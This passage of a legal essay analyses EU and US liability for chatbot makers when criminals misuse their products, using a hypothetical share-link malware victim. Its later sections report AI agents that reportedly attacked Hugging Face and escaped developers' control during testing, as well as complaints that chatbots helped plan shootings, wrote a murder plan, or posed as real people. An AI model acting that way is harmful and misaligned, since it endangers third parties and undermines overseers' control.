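The proposal would also have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced. The claimant would first have had to show that the company broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach probably influenced the output, and that the output caused her loss. For systems that are not high-risk, such as most chatbots, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The company could have rebutted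 the presumption.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the governments and the European Parliament. It withdrew the proposal later that year. Opponents, including technology companies, argued that the EU's new product liability rules already made claims easier and that another law would add cost and uncertainty. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He argued that companies would face different national rules and that victims would be at a disadvantage against large technology firms. Consumer groups wanted a replacement, and some of them preferred liability without proof of fault.

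Voss's concern about proof is reasonable, since the company holds the logs and test results that a claimant needs. But the directive would probably have done little for fraud victims. It did not change the DSA's exemptions, and its recitals excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a person decided to act on it. Ana read the instructions and ran the command herself, so a court could well have held that the directive did not cover her claim.

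## Can an AI product be defective because criminals can misuse it?

Opponents of the AI Liability Directive argued that the EU's new product liability rules already made claims easier. Under product liability, victims can often win without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm.

In principle, a product can be defective partly because it gives criminals an easy way to hurt people. But product liability law mostly compensates for injuries and damaged property, not stolen money, so it would do little for most fraud victims in the EU or the United States.

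### When the new EU rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU has corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

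ChatGPT and Claude have been on the market for years, so it matters whether an update is a substantial modification, which would make them new products. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Replacing the underlying model might meet that test, but fixing a bug would not. The share-link campaigns of 2026 came too early for the new rules in any case, so suppose that Ana loses her money and photographs in 2027 through a chatbot that the company launched that January.

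Her rights would also depend on where she lives, because each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven (including France) had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

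In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### Software is a product, but information is not

Under the new directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it online, and whether or not they pay for it. This includes AI systems, so a chatbot and its sharing feature are both products, and the company that develops them is their manufacturer.

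Information is not a product, however. The European Parliament and Council excluded the content of digital files, such as e-books. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice had taken a similar view under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

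Ana therefore has to argue that the software that published the fraudster's page was a defective product, rather than the page itself. The company might respond that this is really a claim about hosted information, and that the DSA's hosting exemption protects the company. The Rohingya plaintiffs lost on a similar point under Section 230. No EU court appears to have decided how the exemption applies to a claim about a sharing feature's design.

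Text that the model itself writes is harder to classify. If a chatbot recommends a fake shop, the company can compare the recommendation to the horseradish advice. The shopper can reply that writing sentences is what this software does, and that the directive's recitals hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. That reply is more convincing when the software acts by itself, such as when an AI agent runs a command that deletes someone's files. When a person reads an answer and decides to follow it, *Krone* is difficult to distinguish.

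### When is a sharing feature defective?

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what Ana expected. A court considers factors including how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A warning is relevant, but it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

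Under one of the directive's recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration. Another recital, about presuming a defect, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A fraudster's behaviour may be predictable, but it isn't lawful. The company could therefore argue that the directive protects people against accidents and ordinary carelessness, not against crimes committed by the company's customers.

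Ana could answer that her own use was ordinary, since she opened a page on the company's domain and followed its instructions. She could add that a product can be defective because it exposes people to crime, since the recitals expressly discuss a criminal who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Her difficulty is that the fraudsters in the share-link campaigns used the feature much as its designers intended, whereas a vulnerability normally lets an intruder do something the designer did not intend. She would have to persuade the court that it is unsafe to publish strangers' installation commands, unchecked, at an address people trust. Kaspersky's warning and the later reports would help her, as they would in a negligence claim. A safeguard the company added afterwards would help less, because a better version of a product does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

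### Which companies could she sue?

The manufacturer is the main defendant, and a business that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if that component made the whole product defective.

In the dating-app case, the studio would be the manufacturer and Anthropic could be the maker of a component. A user with a valid claim against both could recover her full loss from either. To have a claim against Anthropic, she would have to show that Claude itself was defective. Even then, Anthropic would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the studio's design or instructions. The studio's decision to present AI personas as real people looks like that kind of design choice.

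If a manufacturer is outside the EU, as this studio is, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Some online marketplaces are liable if they appear to be the seller and cannot name a responsible company within a month of the victim's request. A search engine that only sold an ad for the product would not normally be liable under these rules.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a voice-cloning program is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the program into a paid app is responsible for its defects. Software supplied in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial, even if it is free. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and builds software, suspects that the directive would also cover a free tool on a company's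 website. The exclusion may leave the victim of a voice-cloning scam with nobody to sue except the caller.

### How the directive helps with proof

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Ana could ask for the conversation that produced the page, any earlier complaints and the results of the company's security scans. This would be a considerable change in countries that give claimants little access to a defendant's documents. Reed Smith notes, for example, that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

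The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage Ana suffered. A missing AI label would probably not trigger this presumption in her case, because the labelling rules are not meant to stop malware.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if Ana shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. She would not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

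The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have offered somewhat similar help to people who sue over a company's fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that politicians are still discussing the gaps its withdrawal left. A fraud victim is likely to fall into one of them, because the new powers over evidence come with a product claim, which does not cover her main loss.

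### Why the directive leaves out stolen money

Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

Under the recitals, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. A business that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay for harm to people, but not for purely financial loss.

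Ana's €7,000 is therefore outside the directive. She might try to recover it indirectly, because the directive covers all material losses that result from a covered kind of damage. If the malware corrupted data on her computer, she could argue that this led to the theft. But a thief can steal a password by copying it, without corrupting any data, and the recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it.

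Her claim for the €3,000 in cryptocurrency probably fails for the same reason, since the thief moved the coins without destroying anything. If the malware had instead deleted the only copy of the key to her wallet, she would have lost the coins through the destruction of private data and could reasonably have claimed their value.

Ana's photographs are covered because they were private data and she had no backup. The directive includes the cost of recovering or restoring files, so if a specialist charged €900 to rescue some of the pictures from her disk, she could claim that amount. The directive also abolishes the old €500 deduction for property damage, and the company cannot rely on a liability cap in its terms. National law determines whether she could claim anything for the photographs' sentimental value. German law rarely compensates people for grief over lost possessions, while French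 courts are more open to such claims.

People deceived by a dating app could have a larger claim if the experience made them ill. Someone who developed medically recognised depression could seek lost earnings and the cost of therapy. The money they sent before becoming ill would still be pure economic loss.

### Did the chatbot destroy the photographs?

Criminals wrote the malware that deleted the pictures, another company hosted the file, and Ana ran the command that installed it. The chatbot company would naturally argue that its software was only the background to these events.

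Under Article 13, however, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability. If the sharing feature was defective and the defect was one cause of the deletion, the company owes the full €900, even if the criminals were far more to blame. This rule helps Ana only after she establishes a defect and a causal link.

To prove that the defect caused her loss, she would have to show that a safer feature would probably have prevented it. The company could again reply that the fraudsters would have used another host. If the fraudsters wrote the whole page, only the hosting could be a cause. If the model added the assurance that persuaded her to enter her password, its text was also a cause, but the company could then rely on the exclusion for information.

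A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the damage. Most people cannot understand an installation command, so running one from an apparently official page does not seem very careless. Running one that appeared beneath a large warning would be harder to defend.

### The American tests for a defective product

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. There, Ana would claim that the company designed the sharing feature badly or failed to warn her about it. She would not need to have bought anything, because product liability generally protects bystanders too.

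California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The jury considers how likely and serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have. Once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

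California courts reserve the consumer-expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Ana could argue that people expect a well-known company's website not to infect their computers, but a judge might doubt that ordinary users have any settled idea of who checks a shared chat.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that the company knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise. Ana would normally have to show that she would have followed a proper warning. As in the EU, a warning does not necessarily excuse a design that the company could have made safer at a reasonable cost.

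AI developers may object that these tests do not fit language models. The National Law Review explains that developers can rarely trace a particular answer to specific programming, which makes it hard to identify either the flaw or the safer alternative. This is much less of a problem for a complaint about a share page than for one about a single bad sentence, because an engineer can say exactly how to add a banner or hold a page for review.

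### A share page with three possible safeguards

Suppose a chatbot's users publish a million chats a month, 100 of them malicious. Each malicious chat costs its victims $4,000 on average, for a total of $400,000 a month. The company could show a warning banner on every published chat, check chats for dangerous links and commands before publishing them, or make new accounts wait two days before publishing. These figures and those in the table are invented to show how the risk-utility test works.

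| Safeguard | Assumed effect | Losses avoided per month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning banner | One victim in ten leaves the page | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Link and command check | Stops 70 malicious pages but also holds up 20,000 honest ones, at $3 each | $280,000 | $60,000 |
| Two-day delay for new accounts | Stops 20 malicious pages but also delays 50,000 honest ones, at $1 each | $80,000 | $50,000 |

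Each safeguard is worth its cost if the company has no others, so a page with none of them looks defective. Once the company has a link check, however, the delay costs more than it saves. The check leaves 30 malicious pages, which cost victims $120,000. If the delay stops a fifth of those, it saves $24,000 but costs $50,000. The banner is still worthwhile because it would save $12,000 for $5,000. A claimant who proposes a delay as the safer design could therefore win against a company with no safeguards but lose against one that already checks links.

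In a real trial, both sides would dispute how many readers Anthropic's disclaimer deterred and how many honest tutorials a command check would stop, because nobody knows either number. Fraudsters would also adapt, perhaps by buying old accounts or moving the command to a second website.

A more basic legal problem with the calculation is that a court might refuse to count stolen money as a danger of the design, because product liability law mainly covers injury and property damage. If destroyed files made up only 5% of the losses, the link check would cost $60,000 and prevent $14,000 of relevant harm. Requiring it would then look unreasonable, although it would save victims far more than it cost.

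### Stolen money and criminals in American product cases

The economic-loss rule is firmer in product cases than in the negligence claims against Meta. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable in tort for a product that damages only itself, because buyers can protect themselves through warranties. That was a maritime case, but California had already limited strict liability to physical harm in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965). Ana made no bargain with the chatbot company, so the warranty argument does not fit her well. Even so, a court would have to extend strict product liability well beyond its usual limits to cover stolen money.

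Her claim for the photographs is again the stronger one, if a court accepts that data is property. Courts have disagreed about this. An Arizona federal court treated lost computer data as physical damage in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), while the Fourth Circuit held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data is not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what counts as property damage in a product case.

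The company would also argue that the fraudster's crime, not its design, caused the loss. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser manufacturers over the 1993 bombing, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to turn into explosives. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal, partly because the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen what the bombers did with the fertiliser.

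An AI company would find it harder to say the same about share links after the public reports of 2025 and 2026. The fraudsters also did not have to alter the feature, whereas the bombers had to turn the fertiliser into something else. But foreseeability alone would not make the feature defective, because criminals predictably misuse almost every popular means of communication.

### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

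American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. The leading ruling for extending it is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that her son died moments after telling one of them he would "come home right now".

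In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. It would cause Ana similar trouble because, although the lack of a link check is a feature of the software, a false sentence in an installation guide looks more like expression.

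The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Garcia's claims against Google, which she argued had co-created the technology, also survived. This suggests that an American plaintiff may be able to pursue claims against a chatbot's technology supplier as well as the company that runs it.

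The ruling established only that Garcia's allegations were enough for the case to continue. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A settlement may show that a company preferred not to risk a trial, but it sets no precedent.

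### Suits over another user's crime

Sewell Setzer used the product himself. Fraud victims are more like people who say a chatbot helped someone else hurt them. Several such people have sued OpenAI, but their cases so far consist mostly of allegations.

In April 2026, families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in a California federal court. They allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that OpenAI decided not to warn the police (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). The plaintiffs in one suit claim that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). If they prove this, they will have shown that OpenAI had specific knowledge about one user.

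In May 2026, the family of Tiru Chabba, who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI and the man charged with the killing. They claim that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, according to Reuters' *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has since asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the same shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another complaint, which alleges that the chatbot wrote a woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

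At least one court has ruled in a case about violence against someone else, but the ruling did not concern product law. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI faces related claims in state court, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg did not think those proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused the deaths.

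These cases could eventually help fraud victims by establishing when a company must account for other people's crimes in designing its product. They would not settle whether product liability covers stolen money, because the plaintiffs are suing over deaths and injuries, which it already covers. Shooting victims may also find it easier than fraud victims to persuade a jury that a safeguard was worth its cost, because the harm it might have prevented is much greater.

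### Would this make toolmakers insurers against crime?

Many people object that this kind of liability would turn AI companies into insurers, who pay when an event happens whether or not anyone could have prevented it. A company that had to pay whenever a criminal misused its tool would pay even for frauds it had no realistic way to detect. It would then probably charge honest users more or remove features they value, such as publishing working code. The same liability could extend to the makers of email programs and kitchen knives.

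Supporters of liability can reply that criminal misuse is not enough, because the law also requires a defect. A knife is not defective just because it can cut people, since a knife that couldn't would not cut bread either. But a company can share conversations without publishing unchecked installation commands under its own name. In the EU, a manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries can restrict this defence and Finland excludes it. The defence should protect a company from liability for a new kind of attack, but not for one that security firms have been describing for a year.

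This reply is stronger for the share page than for the model. A teacher and a thief can send the same request for a beginner's installation guide, and nobody has shown that a model can reliably tell them apart. If a court held the model defective for answering, the company would come close to being liable whenever a customer used an answer dishonestly.

Hindsight is also a risk, because after a fraud a lawyer can nearly always describe a safeguard that would have stopped it. Ana's lawyer could say that a two-day delay would have saved her photographs, which might be true even if the delay would be a bad rule for everyone else. To avoid making the company an insurer against fraud, a court would have to judge the delay by its effect on all the pages people share, including the 50,000 legitimate ones it would hold up.

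## When can regulators and prosecutors act against the maker of a tool used for fraud?

Ana is unlikely to recover her stolen money through product liability, but a public authority can act whether or not she has a claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer regulator, can act against a company whose practices predictably help fraudsters, even if the company did not know about any particular fraud. A prosecutor has to prove more, usually that someone knew the tool was for fraud or intended people to use it that way. Florida and California sued OpenAI in 2026, but mostly over harms other than fraud.

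### The FTC's unfairness test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice can be unfair even if the company never lied to anyone. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury.

Stolen money counts as injury under Section 5, and small losses to many people can count too. The limits on claims for pure economic loss therefore don't hinder the FTC the way they hinder Ana. However, victims cannot sue under Section 5 themselves.

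### The website that made cheques for fraudsters

From 2000 to 2006, a company called Neovi ran Qchex.com, a website for creating and sending cheques. A customer registered with a name and an email address, then entered a bank account number, a payee and an amount. Qchex turned these details into a valid cheque that needed no signature. It either emailed the cheque for the payee to print or had a related company's staff print and post it.

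For most of that time, Qchex did not check whether customers had any right to use the accounts they entered. Account numbers are easy to find, so con artists drew cheques on other people's accounts. Qchex froze over 13,750 customer accounts for fraud, as McKeown explained in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (2010), the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the case. Those customers had created nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all the cheques drawn through the site. (Victims probably lost less than that, since banks would have refused some of the cheques.)

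One woman received a $4,000 Qchex cheque as a gift from a man she had met online. At his suggestion, she kept $1,000 and wired the other $3,000 to a supposed friend of his in Nigeria. The cheque was fraudulent, so she lost the $3,000 and had to pay her bank's overdraft fees.

Qchex blocked internet addresses linked to fraud and warned on its cheques that it could not verify the payer's authority. In 2005 it began depositing between three and twenty cents in a new customer's bank account and asking the customer for the exact amount. But this test did not cover emailed cheques or existing customers, and a customer who passed it for one account could then draw on others.

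Neovi argued that its customers had created the cheques, because the site could not produce one without their input. Judge Margaret McKeown replied that, by this logic, a publishing house would not be creating books, since it needs authors to write them. At most, Neovi and its customers had each contributed, and more than one party can be responsible for the same violation.

Judge McKeown held that the FTC did not have to prove Neovi actually knew of the harm. A company can be liable if its practices contribute to other people's fraud and the injury is a predictable result. Neovi's president had testified that the company expected fraud from the beginning, and it had received thousands of complaints. McKeown stressed that Neovi had itself harmed consumers by creating and delivering unverified cheques, so its liability was not for aiding and abetting.

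The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that Neovi give up $535,358, its entire revenue, and stop creating cheques without proper verification. Six weeks later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* (2010), the same court upheld $1,779,700 in restitution from a business that had processed unauthorised debits from consumers' bank accounts. The trial judge had found that the defendants knew the debits were unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out.

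In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC had used in *Neovi* allows injunctions but not refunds or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still seek refunds if a company breaks one of its rules. Otherwise, it normally has to win an administrative case first and then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

### Would a chatbot's sharing feature be unfair?

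*Neovi* would help the FTC answer several of an AI company's usual defences. The company would say that its model writes nothing without a prompt. Neovi made a similar argument about its customers' input. The company would also say that the fraudsters would have used another host, which could seriously weaken Ana's negligence claim. But McKeown held that a company that helped cause substantial injury can't defend itself by arguing that someone else would have harmed the same consumers anyway.

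Like the warning on Qchex's cheques, Anthropic's notice that nobody has verified an artifact does not prevent fraud and leaves strangers to judge something they cannot easily check.

The AI company's best defence is that nearly all use of its product is honest. Nobody has shown that malicious pages make up more than a tiny share of what people publish through chatbots, and the products have large benefits. By contrast, more than half the value of Qchex's cheques came from accounts it later froze for fraud, and banks offered much the same service more safely and cheaply.

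The FTC could respond by challenging a narrower practice, such as publishing unscreened installation commands. It took this approach with online cheque-writing, where it challenged only the creation and delivery of unverified cheques. In the invented example of a share page, a link check prevented far more loss than it cost, so omitting the check would look unfair even though the chatbot as a whole is valuable.

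Section 230 could still block such a case if the fraudster wrote the page, because the immunity also applies to civil suits by government agencies. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas relied on this immunity to dismiss the FTC's claims that Match.com had exposed people to scammers' messages. *Neovi* did not address Section 230. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case if the model had written the false instructions itself.

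### Why the FTC abandoned its Rytr case

The FTC has tried to hold the maker of an AI generation feature responsible for what customers might do with it. Rytr sold an AI writing service that included a tool for producing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool added specific and often important details unrelated to what the user had typed, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC also alleged in its complaint that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

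The FTC accused Rytr of unfairness and of giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or smartphones, since somebody might use them to create a false advertisement.

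Ferguson later became chairman. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. The FTC cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr agreed to the change, so nobody defended the original order.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception in at least three situations:

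- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that Rytr's case fitted none of them. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review, or that Rytr knew or should have known of one. The unfairness claim failed partly because, without a published review, it was hard to show that consumers were injured. The FTC also thought the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit.

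This criticism of the evidence is persuasive. Neovi had frozen thousands of accounts and received complaints from banks and police, while the case against Rytr rested largely on what its users could have done. A person who writes thousands of reviews is suspicious, but the FTC should have been able to find at least some of those reviews online.

The FTC's reasoning about authorship is weaker. It wrote that Rytr had not created deceptive material itself and that only its customers might have. But if the tool invented product details, as the original complaint alleged, it is hard to see how the customer alone created them. McKeown rejected a similar argument about cheques, and Judge Seeborg later treated new sales copy from Meta's tool as Meta's own creation.

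The 2025 order does not bind courts or future commissioners, but it shows which cases the FTC is likely to bring for now. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) argues that the focus is moving from toolmakers to the businesses that publish fake reviews. Even under the FTC's current view, a chatbot company could be liable if it kept serving a customer it knew was publishing fake installers.

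### The proposal on impersonation tools

In February 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The rule covers a fraudster who poses as Anthropic to offer a fake version of Claude, but not a company that only supplied the tools he used. The FTC had proposed a clause on suppliers in 2022 but left it out of the final rule.

When the FTC adopted its impersonation rule, it proposed a revised clause that would have banned companies from providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for unlawful impersonation. Its announcement gave AI platforms that generate images, video or text as an example. The FTC also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of private individuals, which would have covered callers who clone a relative's voice.

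The FTC does not appear to have adopted the supplier clause by December 2026. The clause's knowledge requirement closely resembles the third situation in the Rytr order, so it might not have made much more conduct unlawful. It would mainly have let the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties from companies that violated it. Since *AMG*, the power to seek refunds could determine whether victims receive any money.

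### Florida and California sue OpenAI

State attorneys general can bring similar cases without the FTC. Most states have consumer-protection laws modelled on the FTC Act, and McKeown noted that states commonly rely on federal decisions to interpret those laws. A state could therefore cite *Neovi* against an AI company even if the FTC would not.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The claims include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the public's rights). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits.

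In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the "fraud" is what OpenAI allegedly told the public about ChatGPT, not what its users did to strangers. The introduction blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, humiliating professionals, weakening people's critical thinking and addicting children, but it does not list scams by users among these harms.

In its complaint, Florida says that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable for almost any task without disclosing in those ads that it can be wrong. A state could still make that argument in a fraud case, on behalf of people whom ChatGPT sent to fake shops. Section 230 would be less of an obstacle because the claim concerns OpenAI's own advertising. But the state would have to show that the ads were misleading despite any warnings elsewhere, such as in the app.

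In the only ruling reported so far, which was procedural, a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request.

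California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, has even less to do with fraud. It concerns the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and other incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI told the state that this had happened over 80 times, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

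California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants civil penalties and court orders to end the danger. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

A win for California would establish little about share links, because no customer told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The public-nuisance claims in both states could matter more, because if a court accepts that an unsafe AI product can be a public nuisance, a state might later argue the same about a feature that attracts large numbers of scammers.

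### What a prosecutor must prove

Criminal prosecutions need much more complete evidence of what people knew. Section 7 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an "article" for use in fraud. An article can be a computer program or electronic data, so the Act covers both software and a ready-made phishing page. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

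The prosecution must prove either that the defendant knew the article was designed or adapted for fraud, or that he intended people to use it for fraud. It isn't enough that he should have realised what customers might do. A person who sells a chatbot built to write phishing emails could be guilty because he knows what it was designed for. A general chatbot is not designed for fraud, so a prosecutor would normally have to prove intent to convict its maker for supplying it.

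The iSpoof case shows what such evidence can look like. The website let paying customers make their calls appear to come from banks and other trusted organisations. Its founder, Tejay Fletcher, advertised it to criminals and pleaded guilty to several offences, including making or supplying an article for use in fraud. In 2023 a London court sentenced him to 13 years and four months in prison. A chatbot company that bans scams and closes fraudsters' accounts is in a very different position.

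If a chatbot writes a fake bank page, that page is an article designed for fraud, and the company has arguably made or supplied it. But the offence also requires knowledge, and a model's processing of a prompt would probably not count as the company's knowledge. A manager who read a report about the customer, understood it and told staff to keep serving him would be at much greater risk. Since December 2023, prosecutors have also been able to hold a company responsible for an economic crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority.

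A newer UK offence, failure to prevent fraud, does not require proof that senior managers knew about the fraud. Since September 2025, a large organisation can be liable when an employee, agent or other person providing services for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An ordinary customer who misuses a chatbot doesn't provide services for the company, so the offence would not normally apply.

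German law also focuses on intent, but only individuals, not companies, can commit crimes there. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines when a provider's representatives could be guilty of assisting users who generate child sexual abuse material. It concludes that carelessness is not enough and that the person must at least have accepted the possibility of a crime. The quality of a service's moderation and the presence of a sharing feature could affect the assessment. A fake installation guide is harder to recognise than an abuse image, so in a fraud case it would probably be harder to infer that a provider's representatives had accepted the possibility of a crime.

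Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so US federal prosecutors could charge an AI company over a page that a fraudster wrote. They would have to prove that the company intended to help the fraud succeed. Florida had widened an earlier investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). There is no sign that charges have followed.

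### When an AI agent enters someone's account

An AI agent could make the toolmaker's role look more direct, because it can log in to websites and buy things rather than only write text. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. If an agent does this for a customer, a court has to decide whose access it was.

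The Ninth Circuit considered this in August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's password-protected account. Amazon said the assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a trial judge had ordered Perplexity to stop in March, reasoning that users' permission did not amount to Amazon's.

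The appeals court lifted the order. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that the users had accessed Amazon through their own computers. Since the CFAA is also a criminal statute, the judges applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about such laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution. The court later declined to rehear the case, according to Everything-PR's *Amazon v. Perplexity Ninth Circuit Oral Arguments June 11 2026*.

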